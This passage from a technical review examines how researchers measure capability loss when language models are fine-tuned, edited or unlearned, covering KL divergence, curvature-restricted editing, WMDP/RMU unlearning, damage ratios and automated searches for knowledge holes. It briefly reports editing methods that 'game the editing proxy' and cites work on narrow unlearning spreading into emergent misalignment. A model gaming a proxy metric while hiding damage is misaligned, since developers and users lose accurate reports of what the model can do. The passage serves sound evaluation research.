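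They also changed KL deliberately. Among all fully correct labellings, they calculated the one with the lowest KL from the original network and used it for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did after reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although it comes from a toy problem.

In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation, but other researchers have found a weaker link. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation. Estimating KL from only 100 examples and pooling different models may have weakened that correlation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Each correlation came from only six data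 points, so any correlation weaker than about 0.81, positive or negative, could easily be chance.

KL on the new task includes the change the developer wants. An edit that replaces "basketball" with "baseball" has to produce a large KL on its own prompt, so a high value there isn't a sign of failure. Shenfeld and colleagues offer a way to choose between edits that succeed equally well. The medical-advice experiment fits their account, since the generally misaligned model also had about twice the KL of the narrow one on medical questions, which the penalty didn't cover. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting by overall benchmark performance, so their results don't show whether KL on the new task predicts a loss confined to one small topic.

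### Lower KL without better retention

Reducing KL doesn't always preserve more capability. *PG-SFT* (2026) trained models on records of software agents at work and measured KL on 120 held-out records. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning reduced KL from 0.073 to 0.043 nats, but the model retained no more of its other capabilities. PSFT, a more cautious method, had a KL of 0.003 nats and the second-best retention, but performed worst on the task it was trained for. KL and retention may therefore be linked over a wide range of KL values, even though nearly halving KL did not improve retention here.

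One reason is that most of KL may have nothing to do with correctness. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL over whole answers into three parts. If the original model answers a question correctly with probability $Z_0$ and the trained model with probability $Z_\theta$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathrm{KL}(Z_0\,\|\,Z_\theta)+Z_0\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{right}}+(1-Z_0)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{wrong}} .$$

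The first term measures how much the model's chance of being right has changed. The others measure changes in its mix of right answers and its mix of wrong answers. If the chance of a right answer falls from 90% to 80%, the first term is only 0.037 nats. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token answer, the total KL was 10 nats, so the lost accuracy could account for less than 1% of it. If the original model was right only 30% of the time, $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{wrong}}$ has a weight of 0.7, so the penalty mainly preserves the model's mix of wrong answers. The paper therefore penalises only changes in the mix of right answers.

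A low average can also coexist with a few important changes. *Sparse but Critical* found that two kinds of reinforcement learning left most predictions almost unchanged. DAPO, the less constrained of the two, had no KL penalty, so most predictions can stay nearly the same without one. The Qwen team measured the changes with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats.

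*Sparse but Critical* also had the untrained model write solutions to competition problems, using the trained model's token choices only where the two models diverged strongly. With the more restrained recipe, changing an average of 38 tokens per solution, about 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to more than 25%. If KL were 0.5 nats at each of those tokens and zero elsewhere, the mean would be about 0.02 nats. A penalty on the mean would be the same if KL were about 0.02 nats at every token.

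### A loss under one system prompt

Whether a capability loss appears can depend on the prompt as well as the topic. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests. The models mostly kept their scores on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but some did much worse on mathematics problems that require long written reasoning, although the training data had little to do with mathematics.

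To test whether the loss was general, the researchers trained a model on a mixture of its own replies and another model's, with a different system-prompt tag for each. Afterwards, the model reasoned worse under the other model's tag but as well as before under its own, so a developer who computed KL or accuracy only under the model's own tag would probably have found little wrong. When the researchers trained all of the weights instead of a small added set, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worse under both tags.

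Most of the lost performance came back after a small amount of training on chat replies that the model had written before the fine-tuning, so the capability was still largely present. The researchers tentatively conclude that the fine-tuning had pushed the model into a style of reasoning that it used badly. Users still get worse answers from the model when it reasons this way, but the developer can fix the problem without teaching it mathematics again.

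### Constraining curvature

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) warn in *CrispEdit* that editing methods can "quietly game the editing proxy", producing the new answer while damaging other abilities. They restrict the directions in which an edit can move the weights, rather than adding a penalty. The restriction uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss on a reference text bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction.

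The method first estimates curvature from Wikipedia samples, for one matrix in each of five layers. It then marks the steepest directions, which together make up a chosen share of the total curvature. At every training step, it removes those directions from the edit's gradient $g$ and keeps

$$g'=UU^{\top}g,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the flatter directions that remain.

This is closer to a KL penalty than it sounds. Ikram and colleagues measure the change in loss by a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part that a straight-line approximation would predict. If $z^0$ and $z$ are the original and edited models' raw output scores for each token, then for the usual language-model loss it equals

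$$\log\sum_v e^{z_v}-\log\sum_v e^{z^0_v}-\sum_v p_0(v)\,(z_v-z^0_v)=\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

CrispEdit therefore limits an approximation of KL on Wikipedia text. Like a penalty, this limit could in principle miss damage to the model's behavior on inputs unlike Wikipedia.

The table gives results for 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. The last column is the share of edited questions that the model answered acceptably when it wrote its own reply to a prompt that included a question-answering context.

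| | MMLU | IFEval | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.5% | 69.3% | 58.0% | 73.5% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.3% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Fine-tuning in sequence | 68.8% | 19.4% | 40.5% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 52.7% | 47.7% | 40.5% | 45.5% | 70.1% |
| CrispEdit | 69.5% | 67.9% | 55.0% | 76.0% | 80.5% |

Sequential fine-tuning almost destroyed the model's ability to solve written mathematics problems, but its MMLU score fell by less than a point. As in the experiment with other models' replies, the damage appeared when the model had to write out its reasoning but not on a multiple-choice test.

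CrispEdit did much better, and it protected mathematics even though it computed curvature only on Wikipedia text. As few as 100 samples were enough. This is good evidence that protection can extend well beyond the data used to provide it, at least for broad skills. However, none of these benchmarks tests facts close to the edited ones, where fact edits often cause damage.

Ikram and colleagues report an average loss of less than 1%. After the ZsRE edits, the average score across five benchmarks (the four in the table plus TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions) fell by 0.4 points. That average combines a fall of 3 points on ARC-Challenge with a gain of 2.5 on GSM8K. The ARC-Challenge score also fell by 4 and 3 points after edits from two other datasets. The scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per benchmark, so a fall of 3 points would mean only six fewer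 correct answers and may be chance.

### Holding out topics as well as prompts

After training with a KL penalty, a low KL on the penalised inputs mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Testing on new prompts about the same topics can show whether the model merely fitted the particular prompts in $A$, but not whether the edit damaged performance on other topics. In the example with two weights, KL would be zero on every new prompt about the protected topics, however badly the edit had damaged performance on other topics.

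A developer therefore needs to leave whole topics out of $A$ before training, then compute KL and count right-to-wrong answers on those topics afterwards. The medical-advice researchers used a similar design to test how far the bad advice itself had spread. They trained on 10 medical topics, then tested with new questions on those topics and questions on topics they had left out. They found no notable difference between the two sets of questions.

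The number of held-out topics matters more than the number of prompts about each. If a developer draws 10 topics at random from a longer list and finds no damage on any of them, up to 26% of the topics on the list could still be damaged, at 95% confidence. Reducing that limit to 5% takes 59 topics. Some of the topics tested should be closely related to the edited material, because a model can lose knowledge near the forget set even when the unlearning method minimises KL on the retain set. The test should also include system prompts that the penalty didn't cover and questions that require long written answers.

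A developer who uses held-out topics to set $\beta$, or to pick the best of twenty edits, needs a fresh set of topics for the final test, because the original topics no longer provide an independent check.

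## Losses measured by subject and by distance from the edited topic

An evaluator can replace the single average with a profile of separate scores for different subjects, distances from the edited topic or kinds of question. Most studies that do this are about unlearning, where the forget set is a natural point to measure distance from.

### Subjects next to the forget set

In 2024, researchers released WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects such as biosecurity, together with an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU disrupts the hidden states a model computes while reading text about the subject. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write RMU's loss on the forget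 set as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2,$$

where $M_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state at an intermediate layer for a forget-set text $x$, $u$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. Training pulls the hidden states for all forget-set texts towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers have little left from which to work out an answer. A second term, weighted by $\lambda$, preserves the model's behaviour on the retain set.

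Fan and colleagues used plain text about biosecurity as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. Ordinary biology falls between the two. If a passage about vaccines produces hidden states similar to those of the forget set, RMU will probably disrupt them too, and a general retain set contains few such passages to prevent this. After RMU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 27% on WMDP, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 60% on MMLU. The MMLU score is an average across subjects, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell more in biology than in history.

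MMLU has separate scores for virology and college biology, so a developer can compare the change in each with the overall change. If the virology score falls sharply and the college biology score doesn't, the loss has stayed close to the edited topic, but if both fall, it has spread through biology. The overall mean hardly separates these cases, because a 30-point fall on a 100-question subject lowers it by only about 0.2 points.

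A fall in the virology score is harder to interpret than a fall in the college biology score, because some virology questions may test knowledge the developer wanted to remove. The developer has to decide before unlearning which of those questions the model should still answer. The scores are imprecise, since a fall of 3 points in college biology means only about four more wrong answers. It is also hard to tell from a subject's name how close its questions are to the forget set.

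### Three distances from the forget set

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured distance from the edited topic directly. They split Wikipedia articles into passages, converted each passage into a vector that represents its meaning, and grouped nearby vectors into ten clusters, or domains. They drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each domain, 100 sets in all, and unlearned each set separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three algorithms.

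Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the forget set less probable. NPO (negative preference optimization) also lowers the forget set's probability, but makes smaller changes once that probability is well below what the original model gave it. UNDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own output scores.

For every unlearned model, Su and colleagues calculated the ratio of perplexity after unlearning to perplexity before it on the forget set, on other passages in the same domain and on passages in the other nine domains. They also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and gave them, without the text, to the Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent.

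| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | Forget set | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity after ÷ before | 5.20 | 3.80 | 2.42 |
| Approximate rise in loss per token (nats) | 1.65 | 1.34 | 0.88 |
| Question accuracy before | 61.4% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Question accuracy after | 52.1% | 54.3% | 56.2% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −9.3 | −3.6 | −2.9 |

Gradient ascent did the most damage on the forget set and the least in other domains, but even there the damage was large. Although the profile shows where the damage was worst, a general average would certainly have been enough to detect it. Most general text is far from any one forget set, so perplexity on a random sample of Wikipedia would have more than doubled. By comparison, a thousand MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL raised the loss on Wikipedia text by about 0.006 nats.

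The order was the same in all six combinations of model and algorithm, but the amounts differed greatly. On the forget set, gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity almost 13-fold, while NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity by only 5% to 65%, depending on the model. NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage outside the forget set, but they also had much less effect on the text they were supposed to remove.

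The "other domains" figure is itself an average. When Su and colleagues plotted every pair of domains for the two milder algorithms, some forget sets caused wider damage than others, and some domains were more easily damaged. Under gradient ascent, many individual passages had much larger rises in perplexity than the average. A narrow topic in a distant domain could therefore suffer badly while the distant domains as a group looked only mildly affected. (The paper also gives a 2.15-fold variation between forget sets, but that number equals 5.20 divided by 2.42, so it may describe the difference between the forget set and other domains instead.)

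The question test confirms that some knowledge was lost, but the damage looks more local on this test than it does by perplexity. In other domains, the loss per token rose about half as much as on the forget set, while accuracy fell less than a third as much. One possible reason is that every passage came from Wikipedia. Gradient ascent may have made Wikipedia's style less probable along with its content, which would raise perplexity on distant articles without removing any facts.

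The questions also separate the forget set from other material better than they separate the same domain from other domains. The falls for the same domain and for other domains differ by only 0.7 points, and Su and colleagues report no margin of error. A fivefold rise in perplexity did not mean that the target knowledge was gone, since the model still answered 52% of questions about it correctly.

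### The damage ratio

An algorithm that barely changes the model will do little damage, so a fair comparison has to allow for how much was forgotten. Su and colleagues define a damage ratio for a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$:

$$\rho_{f,e}=\frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})} .$$

The logarithm of each perplexity ratio is the rise in loss per token. The evaluation set's rise divided by the forget set's is 0 if the evaluation set was unharmed, 1 if its loss rose as much as the forget set's, and more than 1 if it rose more. From the averages in the table, this ratio for Llama under gradient ascent is roughly 0.81 in the same domain and 0.54 in other domains, so loss on unrelated articles rose more than half as much as loss on the forget set.

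The ratio is unreliable when the model has forgotten very little. If perplexity on the forget set rises by 5%, the denominator is only ln 1.05, or 0.049. A 1% rise elsewhere then gives a ratio of 0.2, even though a rise that small might have no practical effect. The ratio is also calculated from perplexity, so it has the same weakness as a measure of lost answers.

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage ratio before any unlearning. They described each pair of forget and evaluation sets with 80 features, such as the length and variety of the texts and the distance between the two sets' centres in embedding space. They trained three standard regression methods to estimate the damage ratio from these features. In cross-validation, they held out each of nine domains in turn and trained on the other eight. They kept a tenth domain for the final test.

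The table gives the share of variation in the damage ratio that the predictions explained ($R^2$). Each row uses the regression method that did best in cross-validation, because a developer would have to choose a method before seeing the final test results.

| Model and algorithm | Cross-validation | Tenth domain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
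| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

These predictions are good enough to be useful, though they were tested on only one held-out domain. The distance between the two sets was the strongest feature, and closer sets suffered more damage. On Llama, using distance alone to rank the pairs worked about as well as using all 80 features for UNDIAL, but noticeably worse for the other two algorithms.

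It is less clear how well the full method ranks the pairs. For UNDIAL, the paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in one place, but 0.59 for Llama in another. A developer could still use the predictions to decide which topics to test first, as Su and colleagues recommend, but a low predicted ratio isn't a reason to skip a topic.

### Why some spillover is unavoidable

The theory of gradient descent may explain why an edit affects topics absent from its training data. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning must change a model's behavior on other inputs by at least a calculable amount.

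Every input has a gradient, the direction in weight space that changes the model's output on that input fastest. When the weights move only a little, gradient descent moves them almost entirely along combinations of the training examples' gradients. If every direction available to the edit also affects the outputs on other inputs, the edit can't succeed without changing those outputs.

Suppose the edit has to change the model's outputs on the training examples by a total of $\lVert r\rVert$. Let $\sigma$ be the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter those outputs. The weights must then move by at least $\lVert r\rVert/\sigma$. Let $\gamma$ be the least that a weight change of length 1, in any direction available to the edit, alters the outputs on the other inputs, measured as a root mean square. Awasthi and colleagues call $\gamma$ the tangent-space overlap. For a linear model, the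 two facts together give

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)^2 .$$

For a non-linear model, they prove the same bound up to a constant factor, provided the gradients don't change much during training.

In the earlier example with two weights, the edit requires changes $a$ and $b$ that add up to 1, and plain gradient descent makes both 0.5. If the output on another topic depends only on the first weight, that output changes by 0.5, and the spillover is $\tfrac12\times0.25=0.125$. The bound is also 0.125, since $\lVert r\rVert=1$, $\sigma=\sqrt2$ and $\gamma=1/\sqrt2$. If the other output depended on $a-b$ instead, the overlap would be zero and the output wouldn't change.

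The bound applies to plain gradient descent. Methods that steer the edit in other directions, such as CrispEdit or a KL penalty, can avoid it for the inputs they cover. Keeping the weights close to their original values is less effective. Awasthi and colleagues found that penalising weight movement in a small attention model reduced it, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

The proof assumes a squared-error loss, few training examples and small weight changes, and the experiments used linear models and small neural networks rather than language models. The bound weakens as the number of examples grows, because $\gamma$ depends on the available direction that affects other inputs least. A small $\gamma$ doesn't guarantee a safe edit, since the edit may move the weights in a direction that affects those inputs much more. The theorem, like KL divergence, concerns change in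 the model's behavior rather than loss of capability.

In one experiment, Awasthi and colleagues moved the evaluation inputs farther from the training examples by spreading them more widely around the same mean, and found more spillover. This seems to contradict the pattern in *PREUNLEARN*, but it follows largely from the design, because in a linear model the same change in weights produces larger output changes for larger inputs. The result does show that distance between raw inputs can be a bad guide to spillover. Distance in meaning may work better for language models because texts on similar subjects tend to depend on the same weights, though neither study tested that explanation.

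### Multiple choice and written answers

Scores broken down by subject can still miss damage if every subject is tested with the same kind of question. Fan and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods with both multiple-choice questions and tasks that require the model to write. In mathematics, for example, MathQA is multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires written solutions. The team worked mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and repeated a comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B.

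| Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning | WMDP | MMLU | MathQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 36% | 72% | 51% | 0% | 14% |
| RMU | 32% | 76% | 53% | 90% | 45% |

NPO and RMU look similar on the multiple-choice tests, but the model unlearned with NPO solved none of the GSM8K problems. Fan and colleagues don't give the original model's scores, so the comparison shows that NPO did severe damage but not how much RMU did.

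This can happen because evaluators often score multiple-choice questions by comparing only the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D. One letter always scores highest, so the test records an answer even when the model doesn't write a sensible one. On one WMDP question, NPO had pushed all four letters to similarly low scores in Llama, and the highest-scoring tokens were nonsense. When asked to write an answer, the model repeated a meaningless fragment.

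KL over the whole vocabulary would detect such a change. Suppose the original model gives the four answer letters a total probability of 0.90 and the edited model gives them 0.001, with the proportions among them unchanged. The multiple-choice answer stays the same, but KL at that token is about 5.9 nats. KL can therefore detect a change that benchmark accuracy misses, provided the reference text includes the points at which the model begins an answer.

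Multiple-choice tests sometimes reveal the damage from NPO. On MMLU, Llama scored 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU. The format can also make a method look worse than it is. Fan and colleagues found that DPO, which here trains the model to prefer refusals on the forget set, had no clear advantage over methods like NPO on MMLU but stayed close to the original model on GSM8K and IFEval.

Written answers can also mislead as a test of whether the target knowledge is gone. Fan and colleagues used another model to judge whether each written answer to a WMDP question implied the correct one. It judged that 70% of the original Llama's answers did, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. NPO's lower score could reflect a loss of general writing ability rather than more forgetting, because a model that can't write a sentence will fail any written test. A low score on the forget set is evidence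 of selective forgetting only if the model still writes well about other things.

Some damage may also appear only after later changes to the model, such as compression. On a test based on books, an RMU-unlearned model scored 59.6 on its retain set at full precision, 55.8 with 8-bit weights and 25.8 with 4-bit weights. An NPO-unlearned model fell only from 55.3 to 48.8 under the same 4-bit compression. A developer who plans to compress an edited model should test the compressed version alongside an equally compressed copy of the original, to separate the effects of the edit from those of compression.

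### Invented answers on other subjects

A model that has lost a fact might refuse to answer or invent something plausible, and these failures have different consequences. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on false answers makes it invent more elsewhere. They removed knowledge about well-known people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct by lowering the probability of true text, training the models to refuse, or training them on false replacements.

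They measured how much accuracy fell on the retain set for each point of accuracy lost on the forget set, and called this the retain cost. It resembles the damage ratio but uses accuracy instead of perplexity. They also tested the models on HaluEval, a general benchmark for hallucination (invented or unsupported content), where higher scores mean less hallucination.

| Method | Trained response | Retain cost, Llama | HaluEval, Llama | HaluEval, Mistral |
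|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Gradient ascent | None | 0.28 | 65.7% | 77.2% |
| NPO | None | 0.33 | 66.2% | 79.5% |
| RT | Refusal | 0.44 | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| DPO | Refusal | 0.54 | 91.8% | 71.5% |
| DPO | False answer | 0.92 | 44.9% | 33.5% |
| CFT | False text | 1.30 | 38.2% | 70.6% |
| AltPO | False answer | 0.61 | 45.4% | 56.6% |

On Llama, every method that taught false content lowered the HaluEval score by more than 25 points. The apparent improvement from training on refusals probably isn't real. Ye and colleagues suggest that these models refuse too often and that refusing raises their HaluEval scores. The pattern is less clear on Mistral, where DPO with refusals lowered the score by 10.4 points and CFT lowered it by 11.3. Training on false answers is evidently risky, but the size of the effect depends on the method and the model.

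In a related experiment, Llama's accuracy on the retain set fell from 92% to 57% after CFT, but it still scored 63% on MMLU. A developer who saw only the MMLU score would have had little reason to suspect so large a loss.

Part of the damage may come from contradictions in the training data. For example, one false passage might place an author's birth in Beijing and another in London. Ye and colleagues compared the gradients from pairs of passages and found that nearly half of the pairs of false passages pulled the weights in opposing directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true ones. When they wrote false passages that agreed with each other, accuracy on the forget set fell to 38% instead of 49%, at nearly the same accuracy on the retain set. However, this didn't remove the side effects, as the score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, also fell from 47.5% to 44.1%.

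These results may matter for fact edits too, because a CounterFact edit also teaches the model a false statement. Ye and colleagues didn't test ROME or MEMIT, which change only a few weight matrices. But a developer who makes many such edits could reasonably add a hallucination test to the usual tests on neighbouring prompts.

### Robustness, default behaviour and conversations

A model can also become less useful without losing knowledge. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's abilities into what it can do when prompted well, what it does by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. It tests these with 28 existing benchmarks and 52 measures, and reports each result as a percentage change from the original model.

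Researchers fine-tuned seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on mixtures of general data with legal or medical data. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data improved slightly on two standard tests, by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval. But its score for multilingual robustness, which covers mathematics and other tasks in several languages, fell by 16.4%.

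Supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture had the following effects on two of the families, averaged over model sizes.

| Ability | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Covering the relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Attempting underspecified tasks | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Length and detail of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% |
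| Consistency over several turns | −16.6% | −10.2% |

Llama kept most of its knowledge but became much worse at keeping track of a conversation, a loss that isolated test questions can't detect. Multilingual robustness fell by up to 29.4% in the Llama models while Gemma was largely unaffected, so the vulnerable abilities may differ between model families. Preference training with DPO changed the models much less than supervised fine-tuning did, and this also held in a comparison on matched data.

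Some of these changes may be harmless or even welcome. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers, and refusing a task that lacks essential information can be sensible. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that whether a change is harmful depends on the application. The percentages are also relative, so a fall from 20% to 18% would appear as −10%.

The profile should also include safety behaviour. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that removing refusals in one narrow domain can also weaken them in others.

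The fine-tuning in *CapTrack* used 60,000 examples, half of them legal or medical, so it was much broader than a targeted edit. The study shows which abilities standard benchmarks can miss, but not how often a narrow edit would damage them. A developer can run the same suite of about 19,300 test items on the original and edited models. With 52 measures, a few scores will probably fall by chance, so any score that falls needs a second test on new questions. The suite covers only abilities that somebody listed in advance, and finding a loss on an unlisted topic requires a search that generates its own questions.

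## Automated searches for losses that no benchmark lists

Researchers have tried three ways to find losses on topics that no benchmark lists. They have trained a language model to write questions that an edited model fails, compared the features inside the original and edited models, and had a language model describe how the two models' replies differ, then tested that description. The developer doesn't have to name the damaged topic, but must choose some text or prompts to start from, and that choice limits what the search can find.

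### Questions built from keywords

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, use the term knowledge hole for harmless knowledge that a model loses during unlearning. A prompt reveals a hole if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set doesn't contain the answer.

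The last condition separates holes from intended forgetting.

The simpler test uses "adjacent prompts". A language model picks keywords from each text in the forget set and writes a harmless question about each keyword. For example, instructions for a pipe bomb lead to a question about how farmers use potassium nitrate. GPT-4o mini then discards invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer. It also grades each model's replies from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually means an incomplete or meaningless reply.

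Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods. For RMU, which disrupts a model's hidden states on text about the unwanted subject, they used a Zephyr-7B model that the WMDP researchers had already unlearned. For the other three, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to forget 50 harmful texts about subjects such as drugs and weapons (the forget set) and used the 817 TruthfulQA questions as the retain set. GAKL combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty on KL from the original model on the retain set. LLMU combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and teaches the model to give irrelevant replies to harmful prompts. NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set.

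| Method | MMLU before and after | ARC-Easy before and after | MT-Bench before and after | Adjacent prompts graded 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5% → 57.4% | 81.3% → 81.2% | 7.26 → 6.96 | 45.7% |
| LLMU | 53.5% → 51.2% | 79.9% → 69.2% | 6.70 → 5.08 | 38.5% |
| GAKL | 53.5% → 51.6% | 79.9% → 72.5% | 6.70 → 5.49 | 75.2% |
| NPOGD | 53.5% → 53.6% | 79.9% → 77.0% | 6.70 → 6.04 | 31.7% |

The original models never received the lowest grade, 1, on the adjacent prompts. After RMU, the model received it on nearly half of them, although its MMLU score fell by only 1.1 points.

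GAKL did the most damage on adjacent prompts, although it was the only method that penalised KL. The penalty covered TruthfulQA, where GAKL's score rose from 56.0% to 58.1%. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which have little to do with chemicals or weapons, and the penalty evidently didn't protect knowledge close to the forget set. The comparison doesn't show that a KL penalty is worse than ordinary training on the retain set, because the methods also differ in other ways. Ko and colleagues don't report how low GAKL kept KL on the retain set.

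The standard benchmarks detected some of the damage. After LLMU, scores fell from 6.70 to 5.08 on MT-Bench, which grades written replies, and by more than 10 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. A developer who ran either test would have known that something was wrong. RMU is a better example of hidden damage because all of its benchmark scores stayed close to the original model's.

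Ko and colleagues repeated the LLMU experiment three times, training all of the weights instead of a small added set. The average MT-Bench score fell only from 6.70 to 6.62, but three judge models gave the lowest grade to between 21% and 24% of replies to adjacent prompts. The average grade fell from 7.33 to 5.24, with a standard deviation of about 2. Their reported $p$ of 0.016 matches a calculation that treats nine sets of replies as independent, although these came from only three unlearned models. With a sample size of three, the fall wouldn't be statistically significant. Because the average grade varied so widely, one unlearning run may do far more damage than another with the same settings, so developers have to test the particular model that users will get.

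The 45.7% for RMU is a real failure rate, because Ko and colleagues wrote the prompts without looking at the unlearned model's replies. But it applies to a narrow set of questions. These concern terms on the boundary between general biology and expert virology, and the filter kept only 105 of 1,000. With 48 failures among 105 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, and it should be wider still because several questions can come from one text. Some of the failures may also have been intended, because the filter compared the questions with a sample of 200 biology texts, and the WMDP researchers may have used other texts for unlearning that contained the answers.

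### A generator trained to find failures

Keywords lead only to questions near the forget set. To search more widely, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Llama 2 7B model to write questions that the unlearned model answers badly. They started it with adjacent prompts and with questions based on the retain set. A judge model scores each question $q$ and reply $r$ as follows:

$$J(q,r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the question is invalid}\\ 10 & \text{if the question is valid and the reply is gibberish}\\ 0\text{ to }9 & \text{otherwise, with more for worse replies.}\end{cases}$$

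The generator could earn a high score by repeating one successful question, so the full reward also pays for variety:

$$J+\lambda_{\text{ng}}N_{\text{ng}}+\lambda_{\text{s}}N_{\text{s}}+\lambda_{\text{en}}H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$N_{\text{ng}}$ measures how much a question differs from others in wording, $N_{\text{s}}$ measures how much it differs in meaning, and $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the generator $\pi$ is. KL is used here to keep the generator close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, not to test for capability loss as it usually is in this subject.

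Ko and colleagues collected every question that scored 10 during this training, then removed invalid questions, near-duplicates and any answerable from the forget set. They call the remaining questions latent prompts. After unlearning with GAKL, the model answered "How can you tell if a mushroom is edible?" by repeating "here". After unlearning with LLMU, it answered a question about losing weight with a remark about the smell of freedom.

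The topics of the failures show how far the damage had spread. For GAKL, LLMU and NPOGD, the search found failures on cooking, history, folklore and entertainment. For RMU, nearly all the prompts concerned viruses, vaccines and related research, even though the generator had also started from Wikipedia topics. RMU's damage was probably concentrated close to biosecurity, although the search could also have stayed on those topics because they were the easiest ones to earn a reward on.

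### The selection behind the 98.7% figure

Ko and colleagues report that the RMU model received the lowest grade on 74 of 75 latent prompts (98.7%). They had kept those prompts because the model had failed on them, so the result shows that the failures recur when the model is asked again, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Suppose a search tries 10,000 questions and keeps every one that the edited model fails. The test set would have 100 questions if the model failed 1% of them and 5,000 if it failed half, but the failure rate on the test set would be close to 100% in both cases. Only the failure rate over all 10,000 questions distinguishes a slightly damaged model from a badly damaged one, and even that would overestimate the failure rate in ordinary use if the search had learned to favour questions that cause failures.

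Results from three stages of LLMU training illustrate the problem.

| Training step | Harmful prompts answered | Average grade, adjacent prompts | Average grade, latent prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.16 | 1.71 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.01 | 1.27 | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.45 | 1.13 | 5.08 |

Between steps 600 and 740, the average grade on adjacent prompts fell by half, but the grade on latent prompts barely moved because it was already near the minimum. A developer who used latent prompts to choose between these two models would have seen little difference. On the adjacent prompts, most of the measured damage came from removing the last 4% of harmful answers. Even so, the search found failures at every stage, including step 400, when no adjacent prompt received the lowest grade.

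Some latent prompts may not meet the definition of a hole. The final filter checked that each question was valid and that the forget set didn't contain its answer, but not that the original model had answered it well. On the latent prompts for LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, the original model's average grade was 5.9 to 6.2, compared with 7.3 on adjacent prompts. One latent prompt was a question about what makes the model feel most alive, which doesn't test knowledge.

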